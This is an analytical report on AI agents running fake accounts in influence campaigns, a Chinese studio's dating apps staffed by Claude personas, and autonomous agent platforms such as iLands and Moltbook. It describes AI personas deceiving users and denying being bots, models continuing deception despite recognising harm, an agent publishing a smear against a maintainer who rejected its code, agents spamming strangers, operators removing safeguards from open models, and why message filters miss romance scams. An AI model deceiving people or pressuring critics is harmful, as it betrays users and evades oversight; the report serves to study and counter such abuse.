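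That reply confirms most of what matters for the five jobs. A company accused of manipulating an election has little reason to invent the purchase of 10,000 accounts or falsely claim that agents controlled them, so Sellek's admissions are better evidence than the anonymous briefings. His account of the purpose is harder to assess, because a researcher might vary the politics of test accounts, but so might a firm preparing a product for clients on either side. Testing whether real platforms detect agents requires putting agents on them, but it doesn't obviously require putting a thousand into an election debate, where the people reading the comments had not agreed to take part in a test.

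IntelEye's earlier work doesn't settle the matter either. Gee (2024) reports in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* that the company monitored the dark web and did "direct, offensive intelligence work", some of it at the Israeli government's request. So it had experience outside defence, but gathering intelligence is different from posting as invented voters.

The company's size gives a rough idea of how much supervision was possible. The Israel Innovation Authority's *INTELEYE LTD*, an undated company listing, records seven employees. If all seven had worked only on the accounts for eight hours a day, they would have handled 18 accounts per person-hour, compared with about 1.3 at the Internet Research Agency. IntelEye's true figure is probably higher, since the staff presumably had other work, unless the company hired outside help or many of the working accounts were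 idle on a typical day.

### Thirty-five Iranian accounts

The Iranian campaign is the one outsiders can best compare with another source. According to the Times, as relayed by The Express Tribune, AI-generated accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities during the first half of 2026. They shared memes, criticised the Republican Party, and tagged reporters and politicians to try to draw them in. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

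A month earlier, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described a very similar network. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran and posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. These personas ran meme accounts, tagged real journalists and politicians, and spread anti-Republican views and material on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

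The two descriptions almost certainly concern the same network, though this is an inference. They agree on the country of origin, target, disguise, memes, tagging, politics and period, as well as the audience figure. The audience figure alone would be weak evidence, because another Iranian network in Meta's report, aimed at Azerbaijan, had 77,200 Instagram followers.

If the inference is right, this campaign had far fewer accounts than the thousands people talk about. At the Internet Research Agency's quota of 16 accounts per worker, two or three people could run 35 accounts. One person could open them all by hand in less than six hours, at ten minutes each. An agent may still have opened them, but that would have saved the operators very little work. Even together, the three Iranian networks in Meta's report had only 180 Facebook and Instagram accounts, not counting pages and groups. The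 Iranian operators may also have had accounts on X or TikTok, which Meta could not remove, or accounts that Meta blocked before they became active.

Meta doesn't mention agents in its description. It says "operators" ran the network and AI generated some of the content. Meta can see what an account does on its services, but may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent on a distant computer decided to do it. US intelligence agencies may have evidence from the operators' side that Meta lacks. Meta's report therefore confirms that the network existed and gives its size, but doesn't support the claim that agents ran it.

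The network's 31 Instagram accounts had 79,400 followers, an average of at least 2,500 each, and more if the same people followed several accounts. A Meta spokesperson told Axios, in *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, that the campaign had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement. The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing to collaborate on content, but none agreed. That probably leaves the network in Category Two on the Breakout Scale, though it could have moved to Category Five if one well-known politician had agreed to share its memes.

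Memes may have attracted more of this audience than AI did. Meta also removed the social media accounts of the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI had exposed. Its personas were more elaborate, with AI-generated photographs, biographies and research articles, and videos in which they spoke to the camera. The operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising and ended up with about 200 followers for their pages and 200 for their Instagram accounts.

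Much less is known about the Chinese campaign. The Express Tribune reports that US investigators traced it to state-backed actors, but does not give the number of accounts, the target or the audience. Meta's report describes influence networks from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, but none from China.

### What Meta saw of automation

Meta did find automation elsewhere. Its report includes a detailed section on AI in influence operations, and every network it describes used generative AI in some form. Uses ranged from generating profile photographs to running automated pipelines that produced text, images and video. Meta considered these pipelines perhaps the most technically significant development, and illustrated them with a commercial network based in Israel.

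That network had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram. Meta believes the network worked for several clients. Its pages posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Australia, Togo and Angola. Clusters of automated accounts commented on the network's own posts to make them look popular, and the operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". A program used an AI company's model to write comments that suited each post.

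This large network used a model, but the model may have had few decisions to make. If an account's only task is to comment under its "mother's" latest post, the model doesn't have to decide which strangers to approach or when to stay silent. A script can direct the account to the right post and prompt the model for a sentence. The April 2025 network on Claude was smaller, but its model chose among four responses to posts by real users.

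The Times attributed its second Israeli campaign to another private company, and Meta's network could be the same campaign. The network is unlikely to be IntelEye's, because Meta does not list Israel among the target countries.

Press coverage made Meta's conclusion sound stronger than it was. The Jerusalem Post quoted Meta as saying that AI is "now" embedded in systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". Meta wrote that developments "suggest a transition" towards such systems, with "minimal human intervention per unit of output". The last four words change the meaning considerably, because a person can plan a whole campaign and still do very little work per comment. Someone who spends eight hours preparing a program that posts 100,000 comments, for example, does about 0.3 seconds of work for each one.

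Meta described AI agents, which plan, carry out several steps and adapt to feedback, as a "qualitative shift" for which its defences must prepare, but it had not yet seen hostile groups use them "extensively at scale". It also thought that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation. Three or four crude campaigns with a few thousand accounts would be compatible with this assessment, and the Times report concerned the first known cases, not a widespread practice.

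Meta says its existing methods still work, because it found these networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections to one another, which AI-written text does not hide. But its report covers only the networks it caught, so it can't show how many agent-run accounts those methods missed. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. That could weaken behavioural detection.

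### Grades for the reported campaigns

In the table, "reportedly" means a grade relies on the officials and researchers who were sources for the Times article, and "probably" means it is inferred from how the network operated.

| Campaign | Getting accounts | Keeping personas consistent | Choosing actions | Writing messages | Adapting to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | Reportedly model | Unknown | Reportedly model | Model for some content; unknown for the rest | Unknown |
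| IntelEye | Person | Unknown | Model, according to the company | Model | Unknown |
| Chinese campaign | Reportedly model | Unknown | Reportedly model | Reportedly model | Unknown |
| Israeli network that Meta removed | Unknown | Unknown | Probably script | Model for the comments | Unknown |

The claim that agents handled every stage is weakest in the columns for personas and adaptation. An agent can create a persona by filling a profile with invented details without keeping that persona consistent for months. It can also coordinate posts without studying which ones worked. IntelEye's comments did poorly, and it is unknown whether its agents tried anything different as a result.

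### Fewer posts and no surge of accounts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compared 2024, 2025 and 2026 and found no rise in the number of inauthentic accounts promoting Russia or China on X. A rise might be expected if agents could open accounts cheaply and reliably. The company used machine-learning models trained to identify such accounts, and found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts promoting each country throughout. The accounts halved their volume of posts over the period, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. One account, which was created in 2024 and identified itself with the United States, later shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister.

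The company concluded that these operators are not widely using agents to create accounts, either because they lack the skill or because X is well enough defended. They appear to use AI to improve their posts instead. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person would while sleeping.

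To count as inauthentic, an account had to share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, have no open affiliation with either government, and either behave like a bot or misrepresent who ran it. The models' average precision, the share of flagged accounts that met this definition, was 86%. Their recall, the share of all such accounts that they flagged, was 83%. The wrongly flagged accounts and the missed ones nearly cancel out in the total. If the models flag 10,000 accounts, about 8,600 are correct, and those are 83% of a true population of roughly 10,400. The count is therefore fairly trustworthy for the kind of account the company was looking for.

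Agent-run accounts could easily be of a kind the study left out. It excluded accounts that discuss only another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, as well as throwaway accounts that push a single story. A Chinese persona who complained only about American politics would be excluded, as would the Iranian and Israeli campaigns, whatever their methods. The study's recall is also an estimate based on accounts whose true nature the researchers believed they knew, and it may be lower for agents that imitate people well.

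The totals also fluctuated by thousands, so a Chinese network the size of IntelEye's could come and go without standing out. And a steady number of active accounts doesn't rule out new ones, since operators might be replacing accounts as fast as X bans them.

We also can't tell from the fall in posting whether a person or an agent chooses the actions. A person with less time would post less, but so would an agent that reads each conversation and often decides not to post. A timer could produce the nightly pause. The study is good evidence against a flood of accounts and posts from established pro-Russian and pro-Chinese networks on X, but much weaker evidence about small experiments with agents like those the Times described.

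Better posts usually did not attract an audience. The typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, though, an average of about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 responses per post, some from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts were original, compared with 10% across all the inauthentic accounts. An operator with a capable model might do better to build a few accounts like these than to open thousands more.

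### Who can stop a model that anyone can download

A developer can refuse requests or close an account only while the operator uses the model through the developer's service. An operator who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private servers instead. Edelson reports that the groups also removed the built-in safeguards against creating fake profiles and manipulating people, and that no company could then "pull the plug".

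Anthropic's ban cut the April 2025 network off from its model. If an operator runs a private copy of a model and a platform bans a thousand of its accounts, the operator still has the model, the persona records and the software, and only needs to find more accounts. At IntelEye's success rate, replacing 1,000 working accounts would mean buying about 10,000, which could become expensive even if the model cost almost nothing to run. Social media companies and the businesses that supply or verify accounts therefore have more influence over such an operation than the company that trained the model.

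People can still use an open-weight model through a hosted service, though, and DeepSeek offers one. If IntelEye sent its requests there, or to a company that rents out computers with the model installed, that provider could have cut it off. The published reports identify the model IntelEye used but not where it ran. Meta's Israeli network did depend on an AI company's service, so at least one large commenting network had a provider that could intervene.

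Operators do not always choose the model that is hardest to monitor. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, even though Anthropic could see what they wrote. They may have preferred a better model to a more private one. As open-weight models improve, operators who choose privacy give up less quality.

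Governments can restrict the use of a model within their own institutions. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, along with other companies' products developed with DeepSeek. That may protect the agencies' data, but it has no effect on a copy of the model in Tehran or Tel Aviv. To stop an operation there, a government would have to act against the people running it, their equipment or their accounts.

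### Around the elections

The Times report appeared less than seven weeks before the US midterm elections, and officials in Washington worried most that operators would use the technology to target American voters. Israel was closer to a vote, and investigators there were already finding networks. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reported on 28 September that the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter had identified more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. The profiles amplified messages from Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of Itamar Ben-Gvir, and attacked both its rivals and its allies. Those grades remain unknown for who opened the accounts and who chose the targets, because the use of AI to generate the profiles does not establish either.

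Israeli police were also working against domestic influence campaigns. By 26 October, the day before polls opened, they had taken down two networks of social media accounts but admitted that they could identify only a fraction of the people responsible, according to *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* (Turgeman, 2026). Police could remove the accounts without knowing who had set them up or whether a person, a script or an agent ran them.

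## Dating apps staffed by thousands of AI personas

An app studio in China built and ran more than 20 dating apps, whereas the networks described so far used other companies' platforms and could be banned from them. The studio advertised its apps as fully human, but Claude operated about three quarters of the profiles in the feed. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "generative threat group". In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people and counted about 2.36 million messages.

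Fraudulent dating apps were already charging people to talk to invented women before language models existed. Those apps mostly relied on chatbots with preset templates, which struggle with unexpected questions.

### Users, personas and gig workers

The apps targeted Americans, who swiped through profiles and sent messages until they used up an allowance. To continue, they had to buy more with in-app coins, so the studio could profit from a long conversation whether the user was talking to a person or an AI persona.

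The personas talked to users with no one monitoring them. Their instructions were never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The studio set the stages, and Claude worked out how to move each user through them. Ordinary software also helped deceive users. It invented likes and profile visitors, showed users recorded footage if nobody was free to appear on video, and noted who seemed to be growing suspicious that a profile was automated.

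The studio also recruited real people by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed. These gig workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes them as hired mainly for video calls, but the studio also paid them for messages. They barely had to write the messages, because a small model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one.

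The worker's choice took precedence over any automatic reply Claude was about to send the same user. This suggests that Claude also covered for workers who were slow to reply or away. A user could then have chatted mostly with Claude before seeing a real person on a call. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a Chinese commentary, treats this as the main innovation, with AI keeping the relationship going and a person appearing only when someone has to prove they are human. It is unclear how often this happened. Most of the 4,700 personas probably had nobody who could appear for them, since they were given instructions to avoid video calls.

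The studio's revenue is also unknown. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not publish the users' ages or sex, their losses or the studio's name, and that the findings come from Anthropic alone. Anthropic is well placed to count messages its own model wrote, but the 25,000 people are those who talked to a persona, and some may never have bought coins.

### Why the studio still needed people

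Claude could not appear on a live video call, because even face-swapping software needs a person in front of the camera. Following a user back on social media requires an account on another company's platform, and owning the dating apps did not help the studio get one.

The ratio of three AI personas to one real person describes the profiles in the feed, not the number of personas each worker managed. If matches were random, a user with five matches would have a 76% chance of matching with at least one real person, and a user with ten would have a 94% chance. A sceptical user who kept asking for video calls would probably get one before long, and might then trust the other profiles more, which would benefit the studio.

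A few dozen workers could have achieved this if the apps showed their profiles often enough. If the feed instead had the same mix of workers and personas as the whole system, there would have been almost 1,600 workers alongside the 4,700 personas, a large workforce for an operation described as automated. 虎嗅网 argues that a little human labour can now support thousands of false identities. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many workers there were or how many hours they worked.

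### How many typists Claude replaced

The 2.36 million messages average about 500 per persona, or 36 a day. A person could easily write that many for one persona. There were at least 25,000 users, so the average per user was at most about 94 messages over the two weeks, or just under seven a day. That is far more than an opening greeting, so many users must have stayed to talk, though a few heavy users may have raised the average while thousands left almost at once.

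Together, the apps handled about 169,000 messages a day. To type them by hand, the studio would have needed about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day. This estimate assumes 20 words per message, the middle of the range that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) set in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* for an AI persona modelled on romance scammers. It also assumes that a person types 40 words a minute and spends another 30 seconds per message reading the conversation and thinking of a reply. Each message would then take one minute, so one person could send 480 in a shift.

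The estimate depends heavily on the time per message. At two minutes each, the studio would have needed 700 typists rather than 350. Both figures fall by half if Anthropic's total includes messages that users wrote. Even so, 350 is a realistic size for a scam office. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a scam compound in Myanmar with about 300 staff, and about 260 of them (87%) spent their time finding victims and gaining their trust. The hypothetical typists would manage about 1.7 personas per person-hour, close to the Internet Research Agency's quota of 1.3 accounts.

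### From suggested replies to unattended conversations

A year earlier, in the best-documented use of Claude in romance fraud, a human scammer still took part in every conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that sold AI tools for romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent. A scammer could, for example, ask it for a compliment to send to a victim. The bot could also improve profile pictures and write for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, without the awkward phrasing that might give away a foreign scammer. The scammer still had to find the victim, pass on the messages and decide when to ask for money.

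Workers in scam compounds used AI in much the same way. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, usually copying text in and out of it to polish, translate or draft replies. Fewer than 35% described pilots of more automated systems, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported that a model ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that using a model still cost more than using trafficked workers.

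The compounds also kept people in charge of taking the money. Once a victim trusted the persona, a senior scammer took over and steered them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Insiders considered this stage too important to automate, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Users of the dating apps paid to keep talking, so the studio did not need Claude to persuade anybody to make a large investment. This probably made the apps much easier to automate than the compounds' scams, and their success in sustaining conversations is weak evidence that a model could complete an investment scam.

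### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win trust over several days. Participants messaged two partners on WhatsApp for a week, believing both were people, but one was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each morning, its software assembled a prompt from the persona's backstory, an agenda for the day, summaries of previous days and the last 20 messages. If the participant went quiet, the software used a model to decide whether to restart the conversation. The human partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks.

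The 22 people who finished the study trusted the agent more than the human overall and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, the agent and the human each asked them to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human.

With so few participants, that is a difference of about six people. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners had only six hours of training and did the work as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas a scammer may have months of practice. The trust scores are the stronger result because they don't depend on the choice of app, but they too come from people who had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and dating app users can leave whenever they like.

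The agent once forgot a participant's name and another time introduced itself again, but people accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so most participants must have noticed something. Users of the dating apps might likewise have recognised many of the personas if they had known the apps contained any.

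In the table below, the grades for the dating apps are partly inferred from how the system worked.

| System | Getting accounts | Keeping personas consistent | Choosing actions | Writing messages | Adapting to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI personas on the dating apps | Probably script | Probably script and model | Script and model | Model | Probably model within a conversation; otherwise unknown |
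| Gig workers' profiles | Probably person | Probably person | Person, perhaps with a model as backup | Person and model | Unknown |
| Telegram bot | Unknown | Probably person | Person | Person and model | Probably person |
| Agent in the WhatsApp experiment | Probably person | Script and model | Script and model | Model | Model within a conversation |

### Why safeguards seldom intervened

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled from the dating apps. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports almost 500 such apps in the app stores, including one with more than 10 million downloads.

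On the studio's apps, a persona might tell a user that she had a hard day at work and was hoping he would write. A companion app could send the same message, but its user would know that she is a character. The studio's advertising falsely promised a real woman, and its software charged users to answer her. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible from inside any exchange.

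That seems slightly too generous to the model. People who use a companion app have little reason to ask sincerely whether they are talking to a bot, but some of the studio's users evidently became suspicious, and Claude had instructions not to admit it was one. In a small number of sampled cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its own reasoning but continued in persona.

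Other models behaved similarly. Gressel and colleagues gave their persona to Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They tested each model 20 times on each of five questions or challenges, such as being asked whether it was a bot. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

Filters that check each message separately did no better. The researchers generated 250 week-long conversations imitating the early stages of a romance scam and ran three commercial filters on them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of comparable tax scams, which tend to contain threats and urgent demands, but only 2% of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance scams, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying an affectionate joke about a person's awkwardness as harassment. The conversations were synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to real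 ones, but such filters should fail there for the same reason, because friendly messages contain nothing for them to flag.

Gressel and colleagues suggest following a conversation over time and looking for rapid intimacy that turns into talk of investments. This might catch a cryptocurrency scam, but it would be less useful against the dating apps, where the software collected the money and the persona may never have needed to mention it. Comparing personas across the system would give better evidence, because thousands of supposedly real people followed the same stages and gave the same reasons for avoiding a call. Claude had also helped to build the apps, and Anthropic's investigators cite the developers' documentation, so they probably learned things from the coding work that they could not have learned from the conversations.

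### No outside accounts, but many AI accounts

Because the studio owned the apps, it could add personas to its own database without passing a sign-up check, and no outside moderator was looking for fake profiles. The political networks, including the one that impersonated an Iranian activist, faced both sign-up checks and outside moderators, and many operators have to buy their accounts.

The studio instead needed accounts with AI companies. It got access to Claude through resellers in China that supplied and rotated accounts, which also got around Anthropic's ban on use from that country. Anthropic found many throwaway organisations on its service, along with accounts that belonged to the studio's employees. The studio used other companies' models to score the attractiveness of faces, moderate photos and voice recordings, and edit profile pictures. Those companies had even less chance than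 Anthropic of recognising the fraud, since they could not tell from a request to edit a portrait what the portrait was for.

The apps also had to pass review by Apple and Google, and the studio had built in features to hide what the apps did. Anthropic banned the Claude accounts, shared its information about the publishers and their methods with both app stores, and alerted the other AI companies.

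## Agents that join websites while nobody is watching them

The personas on the dating apps had instructions never to admit they were automated. By contrast, the agents of iLands, a platform the company PawLogic launched in July 2026, usually told strangers immediately that they were AI. The iLands agents emailed people and used social media with very little oversight, but nobody has shown that they were part of a covert campaign.

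PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026) describes agents that keep memories and earnings from one day to the next, hire one another and are affected by their past decisions. A user creates an agent, and iLands supplies the software it needs to act on the internet. The agent's actions then depend heavily on money.

### Why the agents wrote to strangers

The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the system in a statement that journalist Ernie Smith (2026) reposted on Mastodon, a social network. Each agent has a balance of tokens, and 1,000 tokens pay for about a dollar of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance lasts roughly 13 to 43 days. After that, the agent must earn money or its owner must pay.

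An agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", which is reversible. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents (about 0.6%) were in that state, but many of the others may have been too new to run out, and Tang said the company was covering much of the cost. The agents' emails made running out sound more serious. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, describing the search for work as "a survival mechanic for me".

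Smith writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen emails in three days. One agent had found a myth repeated on his website's error page, corrected it, and offered to do such research for a fee. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, told the news site 404 Media that he had received about 40 in a week. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that other agents offered to check facts for $20 or to describe what they saw on exposed surveillance cameras.

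The agents evidently chose recipients and subjects with some care, since nearly all the emails to Sebo began by mentioning his research. Yun reported skipping one outlet because of its policy against AI-written submissions. A mailing script would not normally make that choice, but the only evidence that Yun made it is Yun's own email.

Tang said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails that forty agents sent to the same philosopher. This is plausible because, if many agents run on similar models and need money, they may independently decide that a scholar of AI consciousness would be a sympathetic reader. The iLands agents may be making thousands of separate but similar decisions rather than following a script.

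### How many accounts the agents had

Tangermann reports that iLands said in August that more than 700 of its agents had X accounts. By 23 October, the company's home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, listed 5,210 agents that had acted on X, about 7% of its 77,508 active agents. An agent was counted if it had posted, interacted or changed its profile at least once through a "connected" account. The figure doesn't show whether the agent, its owner or the company opened the account.

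There is better evidence of agents opening accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, each with its own rules and administrators. On 7 September, jaz (2026), who administers the Welsh server toot.wales, complained of being "rules-lawyered" by an agent that had tried to create an account. After it was suspended, the agent appealed, listed the activities prohibited by the server's policy, and argued that it had done none of them. It also emailed the server's help line.

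The server then told AI agents it would charge them $100 per account and $10 per email. On 16 September, jaz (2026) published a reply from an agent called Arkady, which wrote that it had signed up that afternoon before reading the policy. It could not pay the fees or name a human owner, which the policy also required, so it apologised and asked the server to delete the account. The administrator joked that it still owed $110.

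Neither post identifies the platform behind the agent, and neither does Michael Szell (2026), of the server datasci.social. He reported in August that sign-up attempts by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks. That is at least eleven times as many attempts as before, but on a small server it could be an increase from two a week to 22. The administrator of another server, posting as proprietor (2026), did connect a wave of sign-ups with iLands, but had heard about the wave second-hand and had not seen it on their own server.

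A separate wave of sign-ups makes it even harder to attribute accounts to iLands. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), a notice from a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, describes someone creating accounts in bulk during the same weeks and changing approach several times within days. One administrator blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. Nobody has published a count of the Mastodon accounts that iLands agents opened, and there isn't enough evidence to estimate it.

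At least some of the agents had trouble registering. Koebler (2026) reports in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* that one asked for $300 to write about its failure to open an account on Reddit, Bluesky or Mastodon.

### Whether it was a publicity stunt

The company made use of the attention. Its home page presents an agent's email to the philosopher Henry Shevlin as a success because it led to a paid commission and a public debate. According to the page, another agent, which wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, was the first in the company's records with verified dollar earnings. The page also mentions a "First Paycheck" programme, in which an agent earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel. That would keep an agent running for about 109 days at the average rate of spending.

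But the emails were poor advertising for a service that was supposed to let agents support themselves. By December, most of the emails Koebler received were about how little the agents had earned. One was a pitch for a $600 article about working for 78 days and making nothing. Another was about 24 agents' shops that had made no sales. It seems more likely that the company built a system that encouraged such emails, then publicised the ones that went well, than that its staff wrote them.

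Tang apologised to Sebo and added a way to unsubscribe. The company was also considering limits on how often agents could write and a check for several agents contacting the same person. But the emails continued. In December, Neylon's *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks* (2026) described agents that had also lectured her on ethics.

### Moltbook and the counting of agents

iLands counted an agent as active if it was in normal or low-power mode, whether or not it did anything that day. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how misleading such totals can be. People could not post there directly and had to go through an agent or the site's programming interface. By February, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the site had more than 1.5 million agents.

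The security firm Wiz, which had found the site's database exposed, reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. The average was 88 each, though a few people may have registered enormous numbers while most had one or two. Wiz also found that a simple program could register agents in bulk and that the site did not check whether an "agent" was really an AI. Many of the registered agents may therefore never have been run by an AI model.

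In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues observed only 27,269 agents during nine days soon after the launch. Those agents wrote 137,000 posts and 345,000 comments, or about 5 posts and 13 comments each. The number of agents observed is less than 2% of the later registered total and much closer to the number of owners. The observed and registered counts cover different periods, so the percentage doesn't measure how many registered agents were active, but it suggests that there were far fewer than the registered total.

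People may also have been behind the most famous posts. Moltbook attracted worldwide attention when agents seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) noted that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) checked for human involvement by looking at when accounts posted. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at regular intervals to look for something to do, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Repeated prompting by a person should make its posts irregular.

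Li used the coefficient of variation to measure how regularly each account posted. This is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Suppose one account's gaps are 3.8, 4 and 4.2 hours, and another's are 0.5, 1 and 10.5 hours. Both average four hours, but the coefficient is about 0.04 for the first and 1.15 for the second. Li applied the method to 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments and concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories.

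The method is good at detecting a person's involvement, but regular posting doesn't show that a model made the decisions, because a script on a timer would also post regularly. *When Agents Talk* found campaigns that produced thousands of posts within minutes. These were probably scripted, because agents that wake every few hours would not normally post so fast. The paper also classed 18% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to steal login details.

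Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* gives reasons to believe that bots wrote much of the site. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent and found that its posts read much like the others. Claude, which powered many of the agents, tends to drift towards discussing consciousness when it talks to copies of itself. This evidence is compatible with Li's finding, because models could have written most of the posts while people prompted the few that became famous.

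### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his position.

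The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts and scheduled reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. The operator said they usually sent it only short messages, such as one telling it to respond as it liked. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.

The operator's account may be unreliable, because the operator was anonymous and had a reason to avoid blame, and Shambaugh could not confirm all of it. But the operator also disclosed the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Those instructions could have made the attack more likely even if nobody ordered it. The operator had also switched between several companies' models, as some influence operators did.

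### AI Village, where people can watch

AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest began in April 2025, shows much more clearly what agents do with their own accounts. Several agents from different developers each have a computer and an email account, share a group chat and pursue a common goal on the real internet while the public watches. In their first project, four agents chose a charity, set up a fundraising page, promoted it on social media and raised about $2,000.

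The agents had some help, since viewers could send them suggestions in the chat. For a later goal, they wrote a story and organised an event in a San Francisco park to present it. The target was 100 people, but 23 came, and a human volunteer had to run the event. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do the online work better.

The agents caused a nuisance even though the public could watch them. In December 2025, after the organisers asked them to perform acts of kindness, one sent an unsolicited thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Nine months later, the iLands agents also sent unsolicited emails, on a larger scale.

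### What the agents did for themselves

The table grades each case.

| Case | Getting accounts | Keeping personas consistent | Choosing actions | Writing messages | Adapting to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLands agents | Probably script for email; unknown for X | Probably script and model | Model | Model | Probably model |
| Arkady on toot.wales | Model, according to its email | Unknown | Probably model | Model | Probably model |
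| Moltbook accounts | Person, script or model | Unknown | Person, script and model | Person and model | Unknown |
| Matplotlib agent | Unknown | Script and model | Script and model, according to the operator | Model | Model |
| AI Village | Person and model | Script and model | Model, with some human suggestions | Model | Model |

Models chose more of the actions here than in most of the influence operations, probably because the owners had little at stake. A firm that sells propaganda has to deliver what its client ordered, but the owner of an iLands agent may be happy just to see what it does.

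### Who is answerable

If Tang's review was right, nobody at PawLogic told an agent to write to Sebo. But the company gave its agents a shrinking budget, a way to send email and a programme to celebrate outside earnings, so cold emails were predictable. Not choosing the recipients hardly excuses the company, just as a business that hired 27,000 salespeople on commission would still be responsible for their phone calls if it had not chosen the numbers.

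The owners are responsible too, but each may have caused only one or two of the emails a recipient got. If 1% of the 77,508 agents each sent one polite message to the same academic, the academic would receive 775, though no owner would have done anything that looked like spamming. Only the company can see and limit that total.

PawLogic also had more control over the agents than it implied by calling them independent. When Koebler asked about the emails in December, Tang looked up the platform's dealings with him and reactivated users' agents that had run out of money. An agent could therefore have started writing to a journalist again while its owner, who had stopped paying, thought it was dormant.

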